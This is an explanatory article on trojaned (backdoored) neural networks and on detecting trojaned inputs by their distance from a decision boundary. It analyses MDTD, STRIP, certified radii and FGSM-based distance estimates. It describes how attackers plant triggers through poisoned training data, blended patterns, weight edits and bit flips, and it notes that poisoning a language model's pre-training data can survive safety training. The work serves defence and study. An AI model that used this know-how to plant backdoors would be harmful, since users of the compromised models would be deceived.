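# Detecting trojaned inputs by their distance from a decision boundary

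## Trojaned models, triggers and decision boundaries

A trojaned, or backdoored, model is a machine-learning model that works normally until its input contains a particular hidden pattern, called the trigger, and then gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance, called the target class. An input with the trigger is a trojaned input, and one without it is a clean input. Ordinary testing does not expose the trojan, because the model performs well on clean inputs. Some defences therefore leave the model as it is and screen each input. One such defence relies on the geometric conjecture that it takes more noise to change the model's answer to a trojaned input than to a clean one. Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) state this idea most fully in *MDTD* (Multi-Domain Trojan Detector).

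### How poisoned training data plants a trigger

The standard example of a trojan trigger is a sticker on a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find US traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. To plant the trojan, they copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and added the altered copies to the training set. The clean stop signs kept their correct labels, so only the sticker distinguished the two groups, and the network learned to rely on it. They also found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

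The trojaned network classified 90.3% of stop signs with stickers on them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, a difference too small for a buyer to notice. A picture of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better as a trigger than the yellow square. The network also labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

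Two measures describe such an attack. The attack success rate is the share of trojaned inputs that receive the target class, and clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attacker needs both to be high. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate over all test images, including those that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would still show an attack success rate of 10% unless the tester left those images out.

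The poisoned share of the data can be small. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that 10% was enough. In a later attack on language models, poisoning only 0.001% of the pre-training data had an effect that survived subsequent safety training. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) cite this attack in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the closing report of a research programme run for the US intelligence agencies.

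### The six image triggers

Rajabi and colleagues tested their detector on images with six triggers that other researchers had published between 2017 and 2019. The table gives their figures for CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In their illustration, the trojaned model classifies a bird as a frog.

| Name in the MDTD paper | What the attacker adds | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
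|---|---|---|---|
| (no trojan) | nothing | 82.57% | – |
| BadNets | a white square | 81.18% | 97.4% |
| Blend | a "Hello Kitty" picture mixed faintly into the whole image | 81.11% | 99.95% |
| Nature | a picture of a coffee mug | 81.52% | 99.99% |
| Trojan SQ | a multicoloured square | 81.69% | 100% |
| Trojan WM | a coloured circular watermark | 81.63% | 100% |
| L2 inv | a near-invisible pattern | 81.46% | 99.95% |

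Attackers create these patterns and add them to images in different ways. A stamped trigger such as the white square replaces the pixels beneath it. A blended trigger changes each pixel to (1 − α) times its old value plus α times the trigger's value, with α small enough that the original picture still dominates. For the coloured square and the watermark, the attacker computes colours that strongly activate particular neurons in the network. For the near-invisible trigger, the attacker penalises the overall magnitude of the added pattern to keep it too faint to notice.

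On CIFAR10, the trojan lowers the model's clean accuracy by little more than one percentage point. The drop is larger on Flower102, a set of flower photographs, where the model without a trojan reached only 50.59% and the one with the near-invisible trigger reached 44.71%. Flower102 also had the lowest attack success rate, 89.61% with the white square, among the trojaned image models that Rajabi and colleagues trained without trying to evade the detector.

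### What trojans look like now

The oldest kind of trigger is a fixed pattern stamped on an image. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues covers newer triggers that slightly warp the whole image, triggers that a second network generates separately for each input, and "semantic" triggers, which are ordinary objects such as a pair of glasses. With a semantic trigger, the attacker may not have to alter the image. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example keeps its correct label, but the attacker alters the image so that its internal representation in the network shifts towards another class. Some attackers edit the model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data, and researchers have planted trojans by flipping a single bit in the memory that holds the model.

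Triggers can also be conditional. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues built models in which a trigger worked only on one source class, only in one part of the image or only in one colour. They also built models that responded to a colour filter over the entire photograph. With a conditional trigger, an input can contain the pattern and still be classified correctly, which makes it harder to count how many trojaned inputs a detector caught.

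Trojan attacks vary even more outside image classification. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes text triggers ranging from single inserted words to a writing style or sentence structure, and *Under the Skin* (2026) lists attacks on multimodal language models, image generators and networks that process graphs. The attacker's goal also changes when a model produces text. In the experiments of *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a trigger made the model insert a set phrase, refuse the request, or describe a dog in a picture as a boat. A test that relies on changes in the predicted class does not apply directly to a model that writes paragraphs.

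This is still mostly laboratory work. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and they found no coordinated attack when they scanned public model repositories.

### Who attacks and who defends

*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes how an outsider may get the chance to plant a trojan when a user buys or downloads training data, hands the training to a cloud service, or takes a finished model from someone else. Rajabi and colleagues assume a strong attacker who has the data, the computing power and full control of training, and then passes the finished model to the user. The attacker chooses the trigger and the target class and keeps both secret.

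The defender is the model's user, who cannot access the training data or the training process and for whom retraining the model would cost too much. The user has the model and a modest set of clean inputs with known labels. Some users have white-box access, meaning they can see the weights and the gradients (which show how the model's scores respond to small changes in the input). Others can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the most restricted case, label-only access, the output is just the predicted class. With either kind of access, the user doesn't know the trigger, the target class, or whether the model contains a trojan.

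The clean inputs matter because they are the user's only evidence of normal behaviour. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on trojan defences, call a trusted clean set a standard assumption in the field. But somebody has to collect that set, and a few bad items can weaken the defence. One TrojAI team built a defence that compares each input with 300 clean reference images. When the team swapped five of the 300 for poisoned ones, the rate at which attacks got through rose from 17.8% to 25.7%. That was a different kind of defence, but a detector that learns what is normal from clean inputs is exposed to the same risk.

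### Cleaning a model, judging a model, judging an input

Research papers use "trojan defence" for several very different tasks. One is to clean the model, by pruning suspicious neurons or training it further, so that the trigger stops working. This usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, with no benefit if the model had no trojan, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Another task is to decide whether the model is trojaned and reject it if so. Most of the TrojAI programme focused on this task, and its testers built 19,264 models for it, about half of them trojaned. Some of the detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights, while others tried to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a pattern that forces the model to give a particular answer.

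The remaining task, and the only one a boundary-distance detector attempts, is to decide whether a particular input is trojaned. The trojaned model stays in use, and the detector stops suspicious inputs before anyone acts on the model's answers. This suits a user who cannot repair or replace the model, but the detector must run on every input for as long as the model is in use, often while someone waits for the result. Filtering poisoned examples out of a training set, which Abad and colleagues call "malicious sample detection", is a different problem. A training-set filter can compare thousands of examples with one another, including poisoned ones, whereas the user here has a single new input and no training set.

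Such a detector can miss a trojaned input or flag a clean one. Its true positive rate is the share of trojaned inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. A false positive rate of 5% therefore means 500 false alarms for every 10,000 clean inputs, even if nobody attacks. Both rates differ from the attack success rate, which describes the model with no detector in place.

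### Decision boundaries and distances

A classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. If each input consisted of just two numbers, every possible input would be a point on a plane. Colouring each point by its predicted class would divide the plane into regions. The decision boundary is the set of borders between these regions, where the predicted class changes.

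There are two ways to express how safely an input sits inside its territory. The margin is the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. It shrinks to zero at the border. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the input, f(x) the predicted class, δ the change, and ‖δ‖ its size. Size can be measured in several ways, so any figure for the distance needs a norm, the rule for measuring it. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. On the sheet of paper, finding the L2 distance means growing a circle around the point until it touches a border; for the L-infinity distance, the shape is a square.

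A large margin doesn't guarantee a large distance from the decision boundary, because the distance also depends on how quickly the margin falls as the input changes. Suppose there are two classes, and the margin at a point (a, b) in the first class's region is 10 − 3a − 4b, so the boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 10. At (0, 0) the margin is 10. The nearest boundary point in L2 distance is (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 away. The L-infinity distance is about 1.43, reached by raising both a and b by that amount. Doubling both classes' scores everywhere raises the margin at (0, 0) to 20 but leaves the boundary and both distances unchanged.

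Real inputs have many more dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size Rajabi and colleagues used throughout, consists of 3,072 numbers, so the territories lie in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The choice of norm has large effects there. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a black patch of four by four pixels white is a change of 1 in L-infinity and about 6.9 in L2. Shifting every number in the image by 0.01, which nobody would see, is a change of 0.01 in L-infinity and about 0.55 in L2.

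An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to alter a model's prediction. Models without trojans are vulnerable to these too, and the changes required are often too small to see. An adversarial perturbation exploits decision boundaries that happen to lie close to an input after training, whereas an attacker builds a trigger into the model during training. The distinction is not always clear, since researchers have found single perturbations that mislead a model on many different images and so act much like triggers. In a boundary-distance detector, the defender looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction and uses its size as the distance to the boundary. Finding the true minimum is rarely practical for a large network, so the defender estimates it with standard attack algorithms.

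For each incoming input, the user estimates how large a perturbation it takes to change the predicted class, and the detector raises an alarm if this is unusually large compared with the same measurement on the clean inputs. The user does not need to know the trigger or the target class. During training, the trigger appeared repeatedly with the target class on many different pictures, so the model should assign that class firmly whatever else the image contains. Trojaned inputs would then lie deep inside the target class's region, with clean inputs nearer the decision boundaries. Poisoning does not guarantee this, because an attack succeeds as long as the trojaned input falls on the target class's side of the boundary, however close to the boundary it is.

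## Checking whether trojaned inputs lie farther from the boundary

If a trojaned model outputs the target class whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the picture, its answers to trojaned inputs should be unusually stable. Researchers have tested this by altering the input, by altering the model, and by estimating a radius around each input. In most of these tests, trojaned inputs were more stable than clean ones. However, resistance to random disturbance differs from distance to the nearest decision boundary, so the case for a boundary-distance detector depends on how closely the two are related.

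### Mixing an input with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP* (short for "strong intentional perturbation"), tested how stable a model's prediction is when other pictures are superimposed on the input. In their example, a model that classifies handwritten digits was trained on 600 poisoned images so that a small square in the bottom-right corner makes it predict "7". When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, the predictions varied. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, the model predicted "7" every time.

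To turn this into a detector, the user draws N clean images, blends each with the incoming input, and runs the N mixtures through the model. For each mixture, the model outputs a probability yᵢ for every class i. The user computes the Shannon entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The input's score is the average entropy over the N mixtures, and an input with a low score is flagged.

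With N = 100, Gao and colleagues compared 2,000 clean and 2,000 trojaned inputs. For one small trigger on CIFAR10, the lowest clean score was 0.029 and the highest trojaned score was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹, so the groups did not overlap. For a "Hello Kitty" picture blended over the whole image, the gap nearly closed, with a lowest clean score of 0.0035 and a highest trojaned score of 0.0024. For the square on handwritten digits, the groups overlapped slightly, and a threshold that flagged 1% of clean inputs missed 1.85% of trojaned ones.

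The formula measures how confident the model is about each mixture, not whether it predicts the same class for all of them. A clean image would look suspicious if the model confidently assigned each of its mixtures a different class. When Rajabi and colleagues ran STRIP for comparison, they instead made 20 mixtures of each input and called the input trojaned if at least ten received the same class.

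The stability also depends on the trigger working on every kind of picture. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR10 model whose trigger was meant to work on only seven of the ten classes. The model classified 98.2% of trojaned inputs from those seven classes as the target class, but only 19.7% of trojaned ships and 12.4% of trojaned trucks. Clean and trojaned inputs still had different entropy distributions, but Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP would probably fail for a user who had no trojaned examples to compare.

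STRIP's results are only indirect evidence about boundary distance. Blending an input with another image moves it a long way towards that image. If the predicted class stays the same through a hundred such moves, the target class's region must extend far in those directions. The nearest boundary could still be close in some other direction.

### Disturbing the model instead of the input

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, gave a reason to expect trojaned inputs to lie far from the boundary. A trigger is the same change for every picture and has to be large enough to move all of them across the boundary, so most should land well inside the target class's region. An attacker who computes an adversarial perturbation for a single picture looks instead for the smallest change that works, so the result lies just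 across the boundary.

To test this, they kept the inputs fixed and moved the boundary by adding random noise to the weights of each trojaned model's fully connected layers, the last layers, which turn the network's internal features into class scores. They made 100 noisy copies of each model, ran 500 clean, 500 adversarial and 500 trojaned inputs through the copies, and counted how often the predicted class changed. The models recognised digits, traffic signs and celebrity faces. The trigger was a white square for digits and traffic signs, and either a square or a watermark for faces.

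A little noise in the weights changed the class of most adversarial inputs but few clean or trojaned ones. With more noise, most clean inputs changed class too, while trojaned inputs tended to keep theirs. Jin and colleagues summarised this difference as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned input ranks as more stable than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC was 0.97 for faces with the square, 0.93 for digits, 0.82 for traffic signs and 0.81 for faces with the watermark, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

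The expected order held for most pairs of inputs, but by no means all. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to trojaned inputs that lie closer to the boundary and change class as readily as clean ones. They also chose the amount of noise by trial and error on models whose triggers they knew, which may make the result look better than it is.

The kind of disturbance also mattered. When they switched off neurons at random instead of adding noise to the weights, trojaned inputs still stood out in the face and traffic-sign models but not in the small digit model. Their explanation is that only a few neurons carry the trojan in such a simple network, so losing some of them disables it.

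Noise in the final layers shows how firmly the network's internal features point to a class, but not how far the pixels must change to produce different features. The first evidence from Rajabi and colleagues has the same limitation. For each dataset and trigger, they took 200 clean inputs from the target class and 200 trojaned inputs that the model assigned to that class, and plotted the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer with t-SNE, a method that draws similar items close together. The two groups formed separate clusters in most plots, so the model reaches the same answer from different features, but the plots cannot show which group is nearer to a boundary.

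### The certified radii in the MDTD experiments

Rajabi and colleagues tested six triggers on each of five datasets. In each of these 30 cases, they estimated a certified radius for 200 clean and 200 trojaned inputs. A certified radius is a distance from the input within which a noise-averaged version of the model is guaranteed, with stated confidence, to keep the same prediction. The datasets were CIFAR10, Flower102, CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table gives the mean radius, with the standard deviation in brackets.

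| Inputs | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | GTSRB | SVHN | Flower102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.015 (0.046) | 0.005 (0.045) | 0.308 (0.326) | 0.255 (0.268) | 0.038 (0.173) |
| BadNets | 0.875 (0.035) | 0.657 (0.132) | 0.663 (0.234) | 0.727 (0.178) | 0.189 (0.163) |
| Blend | 0.308 (0.216) | 0.103 (0.131) | 0.749 (0.227) | 0.651 (0.271) | 0.634 (0.302) |
| Nature | 0.893 (0.000) | 0.880 (0.017) | 0.882 (0.068) | 0.887 (0.035) | 0.875 (0.07) |
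| Trojan SQ | 0.893 (0.0001) | 0.759 (0.047) | 0.857 (0.106) | 0.879 (0.083) | 0.893 (0.001) |
| Trojan WM | 0.893 (0.0001) | 0.893 (0.0001) | 0.499 (0.235) | 0.882 (0.062) | 0.893 (0.001) |
| L2 inv | 0.648 (0.059) | 0.596 (0.036) | 0.239 (0.148) | 0.893 (0.0001) | 0.269 (0.148) |

The mean is larger for trojaned inputs in 29 of the 30 cases. The exception is the near-invisible trigger (L2 inv) on traffic signs, where the mean is 0.239 for trojaned inputs and 0.308 for clean ones. That difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain it. This case also had one of the least clearly separated t-SNE plots.

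A detector has to judge one input at a time, and comparing means hides a lot of overlap between clean and trojaned traffic signs. The radii of clean traffic signs have a standard deviation larger than their mean, so some of them must be large. Traffic signs trojaned with the watermark have a mean radius only 0.19 larger than clean ones, which is less than the standard deviation of either group. On CIFAR10, the radii of clean and trojaned inputs hardly overlap for most triggers.

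Rajabi and colleagues also do not say which model produced each figure in the "Clean" row. They trained seven models for each dataset, one clean and six trojaned, but give only one clean figure per dataset, so any oddity in that figure affects six comparisons.

### What a certified radius measures

The method comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Given a model f, they define a second model g. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x, does so many times over, and returns the class that f chooses most often. Suppose f chooses its favourite class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then the prediction of g cannot change within an L2 distance of

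R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and about 2.33 for 99%. If the runner-up has all the remaining probability, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, 90% agreement certifies a radius of 0.64, and 99% agreement certifies 1.16.

The formula works because noise in many dimensions moves an image far overall but only slightly in any one direction. With σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a 32 by 32 colour image typically lies about 13.9 away from the original, but typically moves only about 0.25 in any one direction. If the boundary were flat and at distance 1, a copy would have to move four standard deviations towards it to cross, and only about three copies in 100,000 would do so. The share of copies that cross a flat boundary therefore determines its distance. Cohen and colleagues prove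 that a flat boundary is the worst case, and that the formula gives the exact boundary distance for a linear classifier.

The guarantee covers g, not the original model f, and a neural network's boundary is not flat. f may change its answer much closer to the input than R, as long as the places where it does so are rare enough for random noise to miss. Adversarial perturbations lead to such places. Rajabi and colleagues describe the certified radius as the largest ball in which the model itself keeps its answer, which is more than the formula guarantees. Their table shows that trojaned inputs withstand random noise better than clean inputs do, but it doesn't show how small a well-chosen change could be and still change f's answer.

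The difference may matter most for the clean inputs. Cohen and colleagues trained their models on noisy images because a model trained without them may not classify noisy images correctly. Rajabi and colleagues describe no such training. Their clean CIFAR100 inputs have a mean radius of 0.005 and a standard deviation nine times as large, as we would expect if nearly all the inputs had a radius of zero and a few had a sizeable one. Most likely, noise disrupted the model's classification of ordinary photographs but not the effect of the triggers. A clean photograph could then have a radius of zero and still be some distance from the boundary of f.

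The repeated value 0.893 is also suspicious. It is the highest mean in the table and appears seven times, across four datasets and two network designs, with almost no spread. Hundreds of different pictures are unlikely to lie at the same distance from a boundary. The figure looks like the estimator's ceiling. Even if all n noisy copies receive the same class, the user can conclude, with confidence 1 − α, only that p_A is at least α^(1/n). The largest radius anyone can certify is then

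R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

This ceiling grows very slowly with the number of copies. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies. At the same confidence, a ceiling of 0.893 would correspond to about 180 copies with σ = 0.5, or about 39,000 with σ = 0.25. Rajabi and colleagues report neither σ nor the number of copies, so the ceiling remains an inference. If it is correct, the radii for those triggers could be much larger than 0.893. The order of the means would stay the same, but readers could not tell from the table how large the gaps are.

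### From confidence to distance

Models tend to classify trojaned inputs more confidently than clean ones. Rajabi and colleagues take this as another sign that trojaned inputs lie farther from a boundary.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the argument is sound. The model computes the score w·x + b and predicts one class if it is positive and the other if it is negative. The L2 distance from x to the boundary is

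d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The denominator is the same for every input, so doubling the score doubles the distance. Ranking inputs by confidence therefore gives the same order as ranking them by distance.

The last layer of a typical neural network is linear too, so a confident prediction does suggest a large distance in the space of the network's internal features. But the detector measures changes to the input, and the earlier layers stretch some parts of input space far more than others. Close to an input x, the distance is roughly the margin divided by the size of its gradient:

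d(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖

Suppose a trojaned input has a margin of 12 and a gradient of size 24, while a clean input has a margin of 3 and a gradient of size 3. Dividing margin by gradient size gives approximate distances of 0.5 and 1, so the trojaned input's prediction is easier to change even though it is more confident. A large margin guarantees a large distance only if the gradient's size is limited. If that size never exceeds L anywhere near x, the distance from x to the boundary is at least m(x)/L, where m(x) is the margin.

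A trojaned model gives particular reason to expect steep gradients, because a modest change to the pixels has to move the model from a confident correct answer to a confident wrong one. Suppose a trigger with an L2 size of 1.74 raises the target class's lead over the true class from −5 to 12. If the lead rises evenly as the trigger is added, it crosses zero at a distance of 1.23 from the trojaned input. If the attacker trains the model until the final lead is 24, that distance increases only to 1.44. However confident the model becomes, the distance cannot exceed 1.74, because at that point the trigger has been completely removed.

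### How the trigger's size limits the distance

This limit holds for any model. Let x be a clean input that the model does not assign to the target class, and let t be the change the attacker makes to it, so that the model assigns x + t to the target class. Subtracting t changes the predicted class back, so the boundary distance of x + t cannot exceed the size of t:

d(x + t) ≤ ‖t‖

The inequality holds in every norm, but it restricts the distance more in some than in others. A trigger that changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 has an L2 size of 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74. The trojaned input is then at most 1.74 from a boundary in L2 and at most 0.031 in L-infinity. If the trigger is a picture blended in at 10% strength, the distance is at most 5.5 in L2 and 0.1 in L-infinity. For an opaque white patch over black pixels, the L-infinity limit doesn't restrict the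 distance at all, because it is 1, the full range of a pixel.

Faint triggers therefore leave the least room for trojaned inputs to lie farther from the boundary than clean ones. The one exception among the certified radii is consistent with this, since it involves the near-invisible trigger. However, the same kind of trigger reached the apparent ceiling of 0.893 on house numbers. A low limit rules out only distances above it, and 1.74 is well above any mean radius that Rajabi and colleagues report for clean inputs.

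The size of t also varies between images, because it depends on how much the trigger changes each one. A white square on a white petal changes very little. Rajabi and colleagues mention white flowers to explain why their detector did badly with the white square on Flower102, and the limit shows why that could happen. But white flowers do not explain why the detector also did badly on Flower102 with the near-invisible trigger.

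A slightly longer argument brings in the clean input. On the straight line from x to x + t, the predicted class has to change at least once. The clean input's boundary distance is no more than the length of the line before the first change, and the trojaned input's is no more than the length after the last one. Together they cannot exceed the whole line:

d(x) + d(x + t) ≤ ‖t‖

A trojaned input can be farther from a boundary than its clean version only if the clean version's distance from a boundary is less than half the trigger's size. For the trigger of 8/255 per pixel, that distance must be less than 0.87 in L2. If a small trigger works on most pictures, most clean pictures must also lie close to a boundary.

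The premise then depends on where along the line the class changes, and poisoning does not guarantee that it changes near the clean end. Anyone who has built a trojaned model for testing can check this by fading the trigger out in small steps and noting where the predicted class changes.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem when defining a trigger in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They wanted the trigger to be small but robust, so that the target class survives small changes such as image compression. But if the class survived every change as large as the trigger, it would also survive the trigger's removal, which is a contradiction. They therefore required only that most small changes leave the class intact. They note that this would be impossible in a space with few dimensions but is ordinary in one with many. A trojaned input can therefore withstand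 almost any random noise and still be close to a boundary. Tests using random mixtures, altered weights or certified radii could all support the premise even in a model where a well-aimed change would contradict it.

### Attacks that weaken or reverse the pattern

Some researchers have reported or assumed the opposite pattern. Rajabi and colleagues cite *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, a 2022 paper by Chen, Wu and Wang on a training-time defence, but they do not discuss how its premise fits with their own. The two premises may both be true, since an input can be sensitive to one kind of change and resist another. The claim that trojaned inputs are more robust is therefore incomplete without specifying the kind of change.

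Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, use a measure called the neuron coverage change rate, which records how much random noise in the input changes the outputs of a network's neurons. They write in their introduction that inputs with triggers are notably less robust than clean ones, because disturbing a trigger changes the output so much. Later they distinguish between attacks, arguing that inputs with an obvious trigger, such as the BadNets white square, can be very far from the boundary and more robust than clean inputs, whereas a faint blended picture is fragile and makes its inputs less robust.

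Their experiment covers only the white square. They trained a model that assigned 98.09% of trojaned inputs to the target class, and compared 1,000 clean images with the same images with the square added. With weak noise (strength 8, where pixel values run up to 255), the neurons' outputs changed less for the trojaned images, though the differences were only in the thousandths. But with noise of strength 256, which wiped out the picture entirely, the outputs changed more for the trojaned images.

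This reversal is consistent with the boundary-distance premise, which concerns the smallest change that alters the class. Noise strong enough to erase everything also erases the trigger, and the output of a network that responds strongly to the trigger can change more when the trigger disappears. But the reversal means that a test using a single noise strength could rank the two groups in either order.

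Pu and colleagues make an argument about faint blended triggers but give no measurement to support it, and the certified radii support only a weaker version of it. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the blended trigger had the smallest mean radius of the six triggers (0.308 and 0.103), but both values were still well above those for clean inputs. On traffic signs and flowers, several triggers had smaller radii than the blended one.

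The results for STRIP also conflict. On CIFAR10, Gao and colleagues completely separated clean inputs from inputs with a "Hello Kitty" trigger blended in at 70% transparency. When Pu and colleagues ran STRIP on the same dataset, its detection score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.99 for the white square but only 0.74 for a blended trigger. Since both experiments used blended triggers, the stability of trojaned inputs probably depends on details such as the blending strength, the network and the training.

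### How a trojan changes the regions around clean inputs

The detector compares trojaned inputs with clean ones, so a trojan could create the gap the detector needs by moving the boundaries closer to clean inputs, even if trojaned inputs are not especially far from a boundary. In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found signs of such a change. They took the plane through three clean images in input space and extended it well beyond the images. They then used the model to classify every point on a grid over the plane, and coloured the points by class.

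The classes of the three images covered large areas in a clean model, but in trojaned models those areas shrank and the target class filled much of the surrounding space. Su and colleagues saw this on CIFAR10 and on a ten-class set of larger photographs, with seven kinds of attack, some of which alter the training procedure as well as the data. They suggest that poisoning creates a shortcut to the target class, so a fairly small change to a clean input can move it into that class. This agrees with the inequality for small triggers, which implies that clean inputs lie close to a boundary whenever the attack works.

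The maps are weaker evidence about trojaned inputs themselves. None of the three images contains a trigger, so a map does not show the region around a trojaned input. A plane also covers only two dimensions out of thousands, and the nearest boundary almost certainly lies outside it. Su and colleagues cite the certified radii of Rajabi and colleagues to connect the large target-class areas to trojaned inputs, so their paper does not independently confirm those radii.

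Smaller regions around clean inputs in a trojaned model would help a boundary-distance detector, because its user measures clean inputs on the same suspect model as the incoming ones. They also make it more important to know which model produced the clean radii in the MDTD table. If that model had no trojan, the clean radii are probably larger than they would be on a trojaned model, and the table understates the gap a user would find.

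## Estimating the distance with adversarial attacks

Rajabi and colleagues estimate boundary distance with three adversarial attacks: the fast gradient sign method and its iterated form for users with white-box access, and HopSkipJump for users with label-only access. All three tend to overestimate the distance. A detector can tolerate this if the excess is proportionally the same for every input, since doubling all the estimates leaves their order unchanged. But errors that affect some inputs more than others can cause false alarms, hide trojaned inputs, or make a detector look better than it is.

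### What a successful attack proves

To the definition of boundary distance, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, add the condition that the changed image must still be valid, with each of its n pixel values between 0 and 1:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and x + δ is in [0, 1]ⁿ

Rajabi and colleagues write the problem more loosely:

minimise −L(f(x + δ), y) + λ‖δ‖

Here L is a loss function, which grows as the model's output moves away from the label y, and λ weights the size of the change. The solution depends on λ, so it may not equal the boundary distance. In practice this matters little, because the attacks they use don't involve λ and move the input in a direction that raises the loss until the predicted class changes.

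No formula gives the smallest change for a deep network, so the user has to search. Any change that works sets an upper bound. If a change of size 0.5 alters the prediction, the distance is at most 0.5, however clumsy the search was. A lower bound requires a proof that no change smaller than some r can work, which is what certification provides:

r ≤ d(x) ≤ ‖δ‖

The certified radii in the MDTD experiments apply to a noise-averaged version of the model, so they do not provide this r. Exact certification of the original network is NP-complete, and the time it takes can grow exponentially with the network's size. In practice, the detector therefore uses only upper bounds on the distance.

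If an attack finds a small distance, that proves the input is close to a boundary, but a large distance means only that the attack found nothing closer. The detector flags inputs with large distances, so its alarms depend on the less certain result. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Adversarial Frontiers* for tests of robust models, where a strong model and a weak attack produce the same result.

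### The fast gradient sign method

Asokraj (2023), in *A Multi-Domain Trojan Detector for Deep Neural Networks*, a master's thesis by one of the MDTD paper's authors, sets out how the detector uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The user runs the input through the model and computes the loss. A backward pass through the network then gives the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss rises as each pixel value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and changes every pixel value by the same amount, ε:

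x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

The user starts with a small ε and increases it until the predicted class changes. The reported distance is the L2 norm of the noise at that point. Because the direction stays fixed, the search needs only one backward pass, plus a forward pass for each value of ε.

A linear model shows what this measures. Suppose an input has four values, the model's weights are (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), and the score is 4, with the class changing at zero. The true L2 distance is the score divided by the L2 length of the weights:

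4 / √(4 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.71

FGSM changes all four values by ε, which lowers the score by 4ε. The class changes at ε = 1, where the noise has an L2 size of √4 = 2. This estimate of the L2 distance to the boundary is 17% too high, but the step of 1 is the exact L-infinity distance.

The size of the error depends on the weights. If they were (3.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), FGSM would again need a step of 1 and give an L2 estimate of 2, but the true L2 distance would be 1.01. FGSM gives the same estimate for both inputs, although one is much nearer to the boundary.

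The same happens with images. If each of an image's n pixel values moves by ε, the L2 size of the noise is ε√n, whatever the picture contains. For a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, that is 55.4ε. It is slightly smaller if some gradient entries are exactly zero or if the user clips pixels that leave the valid range. For images of one size, the L2 figure therefore gives no information beyond ε. An FGSM detector ranks images by an estimate of their L-infinity distance, whichever norm the user reports.

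This could make some triggers easier to detect. Suppose a model's prediction for a trojaned image depends almost entirely on a patch of four by four pixels, or 48 of the 3,072 values, and equally on each of those 48. In a linear model, FGSM would overstate the L2 distance by a factor of √(3072/48) = 8. For a clean image whose prediction depended equally on every value, the estimate would be exact. The detector could then separate two images with identical L2 distances because their L-infinity distances differ.

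The method of increasing ε also affects the estimate. If the user raises it by 0.01 at a time, clean images that need 0.002 and 0.009 both get a reading of 0.01. Smaller increments require more forward passes. A binary search needs fewer, but a line can cross a curved boundary several times, and the search may find a later crossing instead of the nearest one.

### Repeating the sign step

The iterated version of FGSM, known as IFGSM or the basic iterative method (BIM), takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

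xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + ε · sign(∇L(f(xₖ₋₁), y))

The attack starts at the original input and stops when the class changes. Asokraj's version keeps ε constant and measures the L2 distance between the starting point and the final one, so movement that later steps undo is not counted.

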